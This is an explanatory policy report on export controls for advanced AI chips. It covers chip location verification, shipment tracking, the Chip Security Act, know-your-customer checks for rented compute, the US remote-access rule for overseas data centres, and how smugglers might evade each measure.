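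The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

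## Can the chips themselves show where they are?

Investigators have had to use customs data, sales records and site visits to work out where Megaspeed's chips went, because nobody tracked each chip after its sale. Governments and manufacturers could change that in several ways, listed here in rough order of how much they demand of a chip's owner: keeping a register of who owns each chip, letting only vetted companies sell and carry chips, putting tracking devices in shipments, and using location verification, which means confirming by technical means roughly where a chip is.

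Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspections, surprise requests to return a chip and timed replies from the chip as highly effective, but give a low rating to tracing chips through export papers. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results.

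### A register of chips and owners

Manufacturers can already use a serial number to trace a server to its first buyer. A register would also record each chip's current owner and site, and anyone who resold a chip would have to report the new owner.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) currently makes exporters keep records of their sales, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records need not list what is in a data centre. Only data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep such lists, and they must also report twice a year.

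A duty to report resale would also make later diversions easier to punish. The original seller is usually not liable for them, and BIS may need another government's help to see a foreign reseller's records. With a register, failing to report a sale could itself be an offence, and proving that is easier than proving where the chip went.

Smugglers won't report their sales, so a chip register needs some way to verify where chips are, just as police can check cars by reading number plates on the road. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random from the register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would inspect each chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime.

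Taking a chip out of a server is routine. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. But newer systems can have two AI chips and a processor on one board, so the owner might have to send all three. The embassy would also need secure storage and people who can spot a copy or a swapped label.

A company could also meet the two-day deadline by flying a diverted chip back, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Asking for 50 chips at once would be a better test than asking for one, because a company could hardly remove 50 chips from working servers in China and return them in that time without leaving customs and airline records.

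### Certified distributors and carriers

A register is easier to keep accurate if fewer companies handle the chips. Nvidia has only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but they supply many small resellers around the world. Under a certification scheme, only vetted companies could sell controlled chips. They would have to report every sale and let auditors inspect their records, and could lose their certificate if they didn't.

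American drug makers and wholesalers already work in a similar way. They exchange electronic records of each package's serial number and may trade only with authorised partners.

Certified carriers could agree to deliver only to the address on the licence and to tell the seller if anyone asks them to redirect or relabel the goods. That would help against diversion in transit. It would have done less to prevent the alleged repacking in the Super Micro case, where the servers had already reached the buyer, who could choose the next carrier.

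Certification also fails if the certified company takes part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege distributors did in the Janford and Taiwanese cases. Auditors would therefore have to check some deliveries with the final customer.

Nvidia itself may be moving towards certification. Cloud companies reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

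### Trackers in the shipment

A tracking device reports its position over the phone network or by satellite, and some models also have a light sensor that shows when someone opens the box. The device works while the servers are switched off in a crate, which is when many of the alleged diversions took place. If Lenovo had put one in each Hao Global crate, it might have learned that the first order was flying to Singapore and Hong Kong, even though the customer had said the servers were staying in the United States.

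Reuters reported in August 2025 that one of the suspicious deliveries American officials tracked had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging or the servers. In the ALX case, one alleged conspirator reportedly warned another to look for trackers.

Anyone who unpacks a server can remove the tracker, and the tracker's battery eventually runs out. A seller that puts trackers in every crate should expect dishonest buyers to find them. But if a tracker stops transmitting in a New York warehouse a week before the servers are due in Thailand, the seller has a reason to phone the end user before shipping the next order.

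### Timing a chip's reply

Once a chip is running in a data centre, it can help to prove its own location. Delay-based verification combines the secret key inside each of Nvidia's recent data centre chips with a trusted server at a known place:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
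4. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal could have covered at most 600 km there and back:

300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 km

The chip is therefore within 300 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

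The real distance is usually shorter than the limit because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, cables don't run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If no chip could sign in less than 1 millisecond, the signal would have had only 1 millisecond to travel, and the limit would fall to 150 km. The server can lower the limit this way only if the chip's minimum signing time is known for certain.

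A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds may come from Shenzhen, or from a Singapore data centre with a bad connection. The verifier therefore looks for evidence that a chip is at its approved site, not that it is in China, and needs a server near every approved site. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion only makes a chip look further away.

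The test is less conclusive near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 2 milliseconds could be on the Chinese side. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same town, so the test could miss a Malaysian company's sale of its servers to another company nearby.

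The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. For a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year. Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100.

### How the timing test can fail

The main threat is a relay. A computer near the trusted server receives the challenge, passes it to a chip in China and sends back the chip's genuine reply. If the chip is 2,600 km away, the round trip over fibre adds about 26 milliseconds, so the reply fails a 2-millisecond limit. But honest data centres often have connections too slow for that limit. If the verifier raises it to 40 milliseconds to avoid failing them, the relayed reply may pass. A fast private cable makes this more likely, since the limit has to allow for slower, ordinary internet traffic.

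The method has other weaknesses that have little to do with speed. Someone who extracts a chip's key can use another machine to respond in its place, but each chip has its own key, so they would have to repeat the work for every chip. Someone who controls a trusted server can falsify its measurements, and some countries may have no trusted server nearby. An offline chip can't respond at all, so a missing response doesn't show whether the chip is in a crate, in a secure data centre with no internet connection, or in Shenzhen after being diverted.

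Avellar and Grunewald rate a method's effectiveness as high if even a well-funded buyer linked to a state would struggle to evade it. They list most of these weaknesses themselves, so "high" seems generous for a timing test on its own. They recommend using the test as a first check, supported by a register that ties each chip to a site, and following up with a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

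The test also cannot begin until the chips are installed, so it would not have stopped Earthmade's 27 servers from leaving Kuala Lumpur if, as prosecutors allege, they were never installed there. But the manufacturer could have required each chip to respond from its declared site within, say, 90 days of delivery. All 27 servers would have missed that deadline, and the manufacturer could have refused the next order.

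### A radio in the chip package

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman and colleagues try to make relays easier to catch by making honest replies more regular. They propose putting a 5G radio, a cryptographic processor and a lock in the same package as the AI chip. The package would send its replies directly to a mobile base station at the data centre, bypassing the server's software and network card, which the owner controls.

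Regular replies matter because the verifier has to accept the slowest honest reply it normally sees. The gap between that reply and the fastest one is the time an attacker can use for a relay. A signal needs about 10 microseconds for each kilometre of fibre there and back, so every millisecond of slack hides about 100 km. In the simulation, the fastest reply took 3.11 milliseconds and the limit was 5.72, a gap of about 2.60 milliseconds:

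2.60 × 100 = 260 km

With ordinary 5G, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of more than 3,900 km by the same formula. The researchers also tested relays of different lengths. For each length they simulated 20,000 checks, which gave these results:

| Length of the relay | Replies rejected with 5G CATS | Replies rejected with ordinary 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 98.8% | 0.1% |
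| 500 km | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G does badly because a chip has to wait for a time slot to send data. In the simulated version, a slot came only every 10 milliseconds. A reply that a relay had delayed by a few milliseconds often still went out in the same slot, so the delay didn't show up in the response time. 5G CATS uses a service designed for fast, reliable connections, with a slot every 1.25 milliseconds.

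Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so in this simulation even ordinary 5G would have caught a relay between them. The improvement from 5G CATS matters more in places such as northern Vietnam. 5G CATS could also catch an idealised attacker 3,000 km away who avoids the normal waiting times altogether, provided the verifier is within 1,410 km of the chip. Ordinary 5G could not catch that attacker at any verifier distance. The published figures for PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that sends the signals through power lines, give a maximum verifier distance of 619 km.

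The lock would stop a chip from computing if it failed its checks. PowerCATS does this by erasing the chip's key after one failure, which is a bad idea if one honest reply in 1,000 is too slow. The chance that an honest chip fails at least once in 1,000 checks is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

This rule disabled 11 of 20 honest chips when the researchers applied it to their simulated results, so they replaced it with short-lived permissions to run, which a chip renews each time it passes a check. A slow reply then stops the chip only until it next passes. The verifier also flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips, all 20 chips with a 100 km relay, and 14 of the 20 with a 50 km relay.

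These numbers come from an easy case, with one chip 300 metres from the base station, nothing in between and no other traffic. A large data centre would have thousands of chips sharing the airtime. The team did not simulate the check meant to expose a fake base station, which compares the chip's answer with the mobile operator's own records. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the chip package and that an independent operator runs the base station. They write that how to set the time limit at a real site without the owner interfering is still an open question.

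5G CATS would also need redesigned chips and a private 5G network at every approved site, so it can't find chips that Nvidia has already sold. Timing replies over the internet is less precise but could start with a software update.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as a free, optional tool for customers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run the software. Customers will use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

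The software covers over 100,000 chips so far. That is a large trial, but Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000.

The new requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not every kind of front company. Janford and Hao Global, for example, were American companies and didn't claim to be foreign cloud providers. The operator also runs the software and can switch it off, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. Nvidia could discourage this by refusing spare parts, updates and new chips to any customer whose machines stop reporting without a good explanation.

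This requirement comes from Nvidia. BIS could impose a similar one through its licences, and its November 2026 rule gives it many more chances to do so. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of sales at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the software if doing so helped its customers get approved.

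### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He then joined the bipartisan group of eight that introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The Act would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

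The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this mechanism could be location checks by signal or periodic audits at the buyer's site, and that Commerce would choose. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. This is a good objection because prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers used advance notice to prepare dummies.

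By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". The leaders had not released the final text, so the Act's mechanisms and deadlines could still change.

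The committee's wording likely leaves a gap for chips already abroad. A server already running in Malaysia would seem to need a security mechanism only when someone sells or moves it, and a smuggler would be unlikely to request one then.

### Security, trust and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing how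 often the location check fails chips that are where their owners say they are.

A more serious objection is that any tracking feature could become a security hole. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", and pointed to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and a few days later its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers.

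Reber's argument is strong against remote shutdown but weaker against a location check. An attacker who took over the system that renews permissions in 5G CATS could stop every chip in a data centre. A location check based on timed replies only requires the chip to sign a random number, which recent Nvidia chips can already do to prove their identity. The new software could still contain mistakes, so outside experts should be able to inspect it.

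The bill's drafters seem to have accepted this distinction. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft avoided mandating a kill switch, barred features that would weaken cybersecurity, and left more intrusive measures for later study.

Even secure software may deter foreign customers. A Malaysian bank or a European government might not want an American company to know where its computers are and when they are running. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft, but Alphabet owns those chips and isn't reporting their location to a foreign government. The verifier could reduce the problem by storing only whether each chip passed, while an auditor in the customer's country keeps the details.

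Malaysian buyers may also feel that the United States treats them as suspects. The sales head at International Computer Concepts told Martin that the licence rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and added work for customers who had already passed checks. Location checks could reduce that burden if BIS gave companies faster approvals when the checks confirmed that their earlier chips were still in the right place.

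### When a chip stops answering

A chip that stops responding to location checks may have gone to China, but it may also have broken down. A few missed checks by one chip should not be grounds for refusing a customer further sales. The number of chips that stop responding and when they stop are better evidence, and other records can help explain why they stopped.

| What the verifier sees | Possible innocent cause | Records that could help |
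|---|---|---|
| New chips never come online | The data centre is waiting for electricity | The site's electricity contract and lease |
| Many chips stop answering together | A power cut or a change of network | Customs records and payments from that month |
| Replies become much slower | The internet provider has changed its route | The provider's records |
| Chips answer from a different approved site | The owner has moved them | The register, company filings and invoices |

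Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 chips and 3,000 of them stop reporting in the same week. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, the company should lose about 45 chips to faults in a year, so faults are not a plausible explanation. Investigators then find that a Hong Kong company paid the Malaysian company $90 million that week, or $30,000 for each missing chip.

The payment alone could be advance rent. Renting 3,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $4.4 million a month, so $90 million would cover around 20 months. But rented chips stay in the data centre and keep responding to location checks. If the chips stopped responding when the money arrived, a sale would be much more likely, and investigators would have good reason to check who owns the Hong Kong company and what left Malaysia that week.

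The same comparison would have helped with Megaspeed, where a bank could not tell whether payments were for renting servers or buying them. If 50,000 chips had never come online, that would have fit Jensen Huang's explanation that some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia could then have asked Megaspeed to plug in a sample of them. If the chips had all responded from Malaysia, it would have been much less likely that the hardware had been diverted, although Nvidia still would not have known who was using it.

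## How would know-your-customer rules work for rented computing power?

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not whether the person using it is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The company that rents out the chip can more easily find out, because it signs the contract, opens the account and receives the money. Banks are in a similar position, and governments have long made them follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify a customer and its owners, judge the risk and keep monitoring the account.

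### From bank accounts to rented chips

An American bank collects a new customer's name, address and identification number, and checks them against documents or independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also identifies anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and one person who runs it. It then assesses how risky the customer is and examines the riskiest accounts more closely, such as those of some foreign banks and foreign politicians. It monitors payments, reports suspicious ones, and keeps the identity records for five years after the account closes.

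Suppose a Malaysian company rents out H100s, and a Singapore animation studio asks for 600 of them for a year. At $2 an hour each, the contract is worth about $10.5 million. The Malaysian company could follow much the same steps as the bank:

1. **Identify the customer.** Find the studio in Singapore's company register, then phone it on a number that did not come from the applicant and ask whether the person signing works there.
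2. **Identify the owners.** A bank mostly wants the names of people, but a chip provider also needs to know where the studio and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Nominee shareholders can mislead both.
3. **Rate the risk.** A studio with 15 employees rarely needs 600 H100s. A customer that plans to resell the capacity is also riskier than one that will use it.
4. **Look harder if necessary.** Ask which films the studio is making, see the contracts for them, and talk to the engineers who will run the jobs.
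5. **Keep monitoring.** Ask again if a company in Hangzhou starts paying the bills or if new administrators log in from China.
6. **Keep records and report.** Record which chips the studio used and when, by serial number, so that investigators can compare the rental records with a register of chips.

For the last step, reporting, cloud companies can send BIS a tip, but they don't yet have anything like the banks' established system of confidential reports. Federal law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report. A cloud company without that protection has more reason to close a suspicious account without reporting it, and the customer can then go to another provider.

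If the checks on the studio cost $5,000, they would add about 0.05 per cent to the price of the contract. A student who rents one H100 for a weekend pays about $96, so the same checks would cost far more than the rental. Banks check low-risk customers less thoroughly, and a chip provider could do the same. It could start by asking for a name and a payment card, then ask for more information as the customer rents more chips.

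### What a provider can see without reading the data

A provider can learn a good deal from records that it needs anyway to send bills and keep the machines running.

| Record | What it may show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who signed the contract and who pays | A reseller or front company may hold the account |
| Number of chips and hours of use | How much computing the customer could do | The customer may rent more elsewhere |
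| Login addresses | The country people connect from | Staff travel, and private networks can hide a location |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one job | Different kinds of job can look alike |

Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, with constant traffic between them, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routines. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use these patterns to recognise large AI training jobs without reading a customer's code or data. However, the patterns would not show whether a model is meant for designing medicines or missiles.

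Many large customers rent whole servers and install their own software, so the provider has no ordinary way to see what they are running. The H100 can also encrypt a customer's work while it runs, which hides it from the provider. Customers have good reasons to keep their work private, since a hospital's data may include patient records and an AI company's model may be its most valuable property. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips and also build AI models, so a rule that let them inspect customers' work would let them inspect their competitors' work.

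Sometimes there are several companies between a data centre's owner and the user of its chips. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed affiliate, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The landlord in such an arrangement knows its tenant and how much electricity the tenant uses, but may know nothing about the tenant's customer, because only the tenant has the user accounts. A KYC duty that applied only to the building's owner would therefore miss the customer, whose identity matters most.

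### The proposals that came first

The US government first wanted these checks because hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators arrived. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

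Providers complained about the cost and about losing customers to foreign competitors that would not have to follow the rule. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training, but left his own 2021 order in place.

Researchers had meanwhile proposed checks aimed specifically at AI. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended them only for customers renting very large amounts of computing power. It also noted that Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying. The January 2024 proposal included similar identity checks and reports, but it applied to American providers, and many of the rentals that now worry U.S. officials are in Southeast Asia.

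The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would instead amend the 2018 law on export controls so that the Commerce Department could require a licence for using a controlled item over the internet, even if the item never moved. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and BIS issued its own rule that November, before the Senate had acted.

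By then the issue had become more prominent. BIS's August review of overseas rentals came after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. According to Stanciuc, the model exposed the gap in the controls.

### The control on remote access

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, rests on existing law, so it applies to the chips and not directly to the rental. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives too much computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

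"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the export rules, so a server maker that sells to a Malaysian data centre cannot ignore a press release in which the data centre announces a big contract with Alibaba. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This requirement is wider than the licence test, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) points out. A provider must look into a Singapore company that is 30 per cent owned by Chinese investors, even though the company may have no Chinese parent and need no licence.

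A data centre's customers can also change after the chips arrive. Because a change of use can count as an in-country transfer, a Malaysian operator that takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence even if the servers stay where they are. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content.

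A provider needs a licence only if it gives a customer access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The table shows how many chips that is.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass the limit | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company rents 90 servers with eight H100s each in Johor, in southern Malaysia:

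90 × 8 × 15,832 = 11,399,040 TPP

That is under the limit, so the rental needs no licence under this control. The subsidiary then rents ten more servers in a second building, and the operator connects the two sites so that one job can run across both:

100 × 8 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

The operator now needs a licence. The ten extra servers count towards the limit because the buildings are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the sites were not linked, the operator would count them separately and each would be under the limit.

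How to count several customers is less clear. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one building, each is far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add up their computing power or ask BIS. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be important subjects in the public comments.

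The limit also applies to how fast the rented chips can compute, not how much computing they do. A Chinese company would exceed it by renting 1,000 H100s for one day (24,000 chip-hours) but not by renting 700 for a year (6.1 million chip-hours).

A customer can have up to 757 H100s without a licence, which is enough to train a serious model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same job would take about five months on 757 H100s. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit should slow Chinese companies at the frontier much more than those a year or two behind it.

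### Exceptions and existing customers

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users, are exempt. The chips must be used only for this purpose, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

It will be hard to check that a customer uses exempt chips "exclusively" for recommender systems. ByteDance needs recommender systems for TikTok and also builds chatbots, and the same H100s can do both jobs. Newer recommender systems use some of the same methods as chatbots, so an operator may not be able to tell them apart by power use and network traffic. To avoid relying only on the customer's word, the operator could put the exempt chips on a separate network and compare the amount of computing with how many users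 the app has. It could also let an independent auditor inspect a few jobs under a confidentiality agreement.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so an operator mainly risks getting no more chips. BIS reviews the applications case by case. But a Chinese company that wants to install its own H200s in Malaysia should still expect a refusal, so renting remains the easier way to get computing power lawfully.

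The control does not seem to cover companies with Chinese owners but no Chinese headquarters or parent. It also does not seem to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping the use of data centres in third countries. The 2024 proposal would have covered providers in the United States, at least by making them identify their customers.

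*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed, but not entirely reversed, its older position on cloud computing.

### Ways around customer checks

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers try to avoid the report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was earned legally. A company that wants more computing power than the limit allows could similarly split its order among providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, each order is about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. The total is 33.2 million, almost three times the limit.

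US export rules prohibit transactions intended to evade them, so a customer who splits an order for that reason may still be breaking the law. Such splitting is hard to detect. A provider could ask a large customer what computing power it rents elsewhere, just as a mortgage lender asks about other loans, and a false answer would be useful evidence later. Investigators can also check what developers report about finished models, since many publish the number and type of chips they used, as DeepSeek did for V3. If a company has trained a model that needed 2,000 H100s and no provider has a licence to serve it, BIS has a good reason to ask where it got the chips.

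Splitting work between providers to evade the limit is also harder for a very large training run than for a popular chatbot. Chips training one model exchange results constantly, and connections between separate providers are much slower than those inside a data centre. Researchers have trained models across distant sites, but this takes special methods and usually slows training somewhat. A chatbot's work is easy to divide because each user's question can go to a different data centre.

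Resellers hide the final customer from the operator, much as correspondent accounts hide the final customer from banks. The new control covers "indirect" access, so an operator can't avoid it by putting a reseller in between. But the operator has to know about the final customer. The operator could require resellers to name anyone who uses more than, say, 100 H100s, and keep the right to check. A reseller that rents 2,000 chips and refuses to name any users is a much better target for an investigation than one that lists 50 small customers.

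A subsidiary in Singapore gives a Chinese company a local address and often a local bank account. The control still covers the subsidiary because of its parent, and the parent's published accounts often list its subsidiaries. A company that moves its headquarters is a harder case. The AI start-up Manus, for example, openly moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. After such a move, the provider has to judge whether the company's senior managers and main decision-making have moved too.

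Borrowed identities are probably easiest to catch when the order is large. Someone may open an account in the name of a real company that knows nothing about it, as criminals do at banks, but a phone call to that company would expose this. A customer renting 758 H100s spends about $13 million a year and will probably want help from the provider's engineers. Those engineers would notice fairly soon if the people on the calls knew nothing about the business they claimed to work for. A small automated account wouldn't give them that chance, but it would also provide little computing power.

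### What providers could learn from each other

When a customer splits an order among several providers, no single provider can see the total, however good its checks are. If the three providers in the earlier example reported their large customers to one office, the office could add up the orders and find that they came to 2,100 H100s. It would need only the customer's identity, its ultimate parent and the amount of computing power, so nobody would have to hand over data or models. If the total passed 12 million TPP, the office could contact the providers.

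A customer could get around checks based on names alone by ordering through a different subsidiary each time. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies taking part in financial transactions, could partly solve this problem because its public record can include a company's direct and ultimate parents. An office that grouped orders by ultimate parent would link openly owned subsidiaries, but it would still count front companies with no recorded connection as separate customers.

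Banks already share some information directly with each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected money laundering, provided they meet its conditions. In April 2024, Singapore's central bank started COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share details of a customer whose behaviour raises enough red flags. It focuses on the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation, which are all close to the problems in chip diversion. Chip providers could copy its most useful feature, which is that banks share information only about suspicious customers.

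A system limited to reports on suspicious customers could miss an order carefully split into parts that each look normal. Finding such orders requires reports on every large customer, which would intrude more on privacy. The amount of computing power a start-up rents can reveal when it is training a new model and roughly how large the model is. Leaked reports would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Five Dutch banks began a project in 2020 to monitor their payments jointly. The Dutch privacy regulator warned that such plans amounted to mass surveillance, and the banks later wound the project down as new EU rules restricted what they could share.

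Cloud companies also compete with each other, so if they could see one another's customers and volumes, they could more easily divide the market or keep prices high, and competition authorities would object. An independent office is therefore safer than a shared database, because it could warn a provider without naming the others. The office would also need a way for customers to challenge mistakes, because a false match could stop an honest company from renting chips anywhere.

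Checking customers would take a larger share of revenue from small providers than from large ones. If a proper customer-checking team costs $500,000 a year, a provider with 1,000 H100s, all rented full-time at $2 an hour, would spend 2.9 per cent of its $17.5 million annual revenue on the team. A provider with 100,000 would spend 0.03 per cent. Small providers could share an outside checking service, but each would still need someone with the authority to refuse a profitable customer.

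### How industry and governments have reacted

BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury knows more than any other department about customer checks at banks, but BIS has to decide licence applications and judge whether a data centre has checked its customers thoroughly enough.

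*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), a CSIS analysis published the day before the rule took effect, considers its implications for industry and for competition with China. The implications for industry are large in Malaysia, where data centres attracted nearly $100 billion of investment after 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts data centre and cloud investment there at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and reports that projects depending on demand from Chinese AI companies are now at risk. Operators of these projects may still need a licence to serve a customer after checks have confirmed its identity.

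Much of the early criticism was about uncertainty. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for better guidance and support for companies facing the licence requirements. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also asked Washington to clarify the rules on data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His request was sensible because many Malaysian operators rent space to companies that have customers of their own.

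Johari nevertheless said that operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. According to Tan, by 24 November the government was also preparing an advisory for operators after the United States targeted entities in Malaysia. A warning about particular companies will help operators refuse them, but like any list of names, it can miss buyers who use a different company.

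Singapore has been more reserved. EconoTimes reports that two of its ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting companies and American officials, and looking for ways to give Singapore businesses trusted access to the technology.

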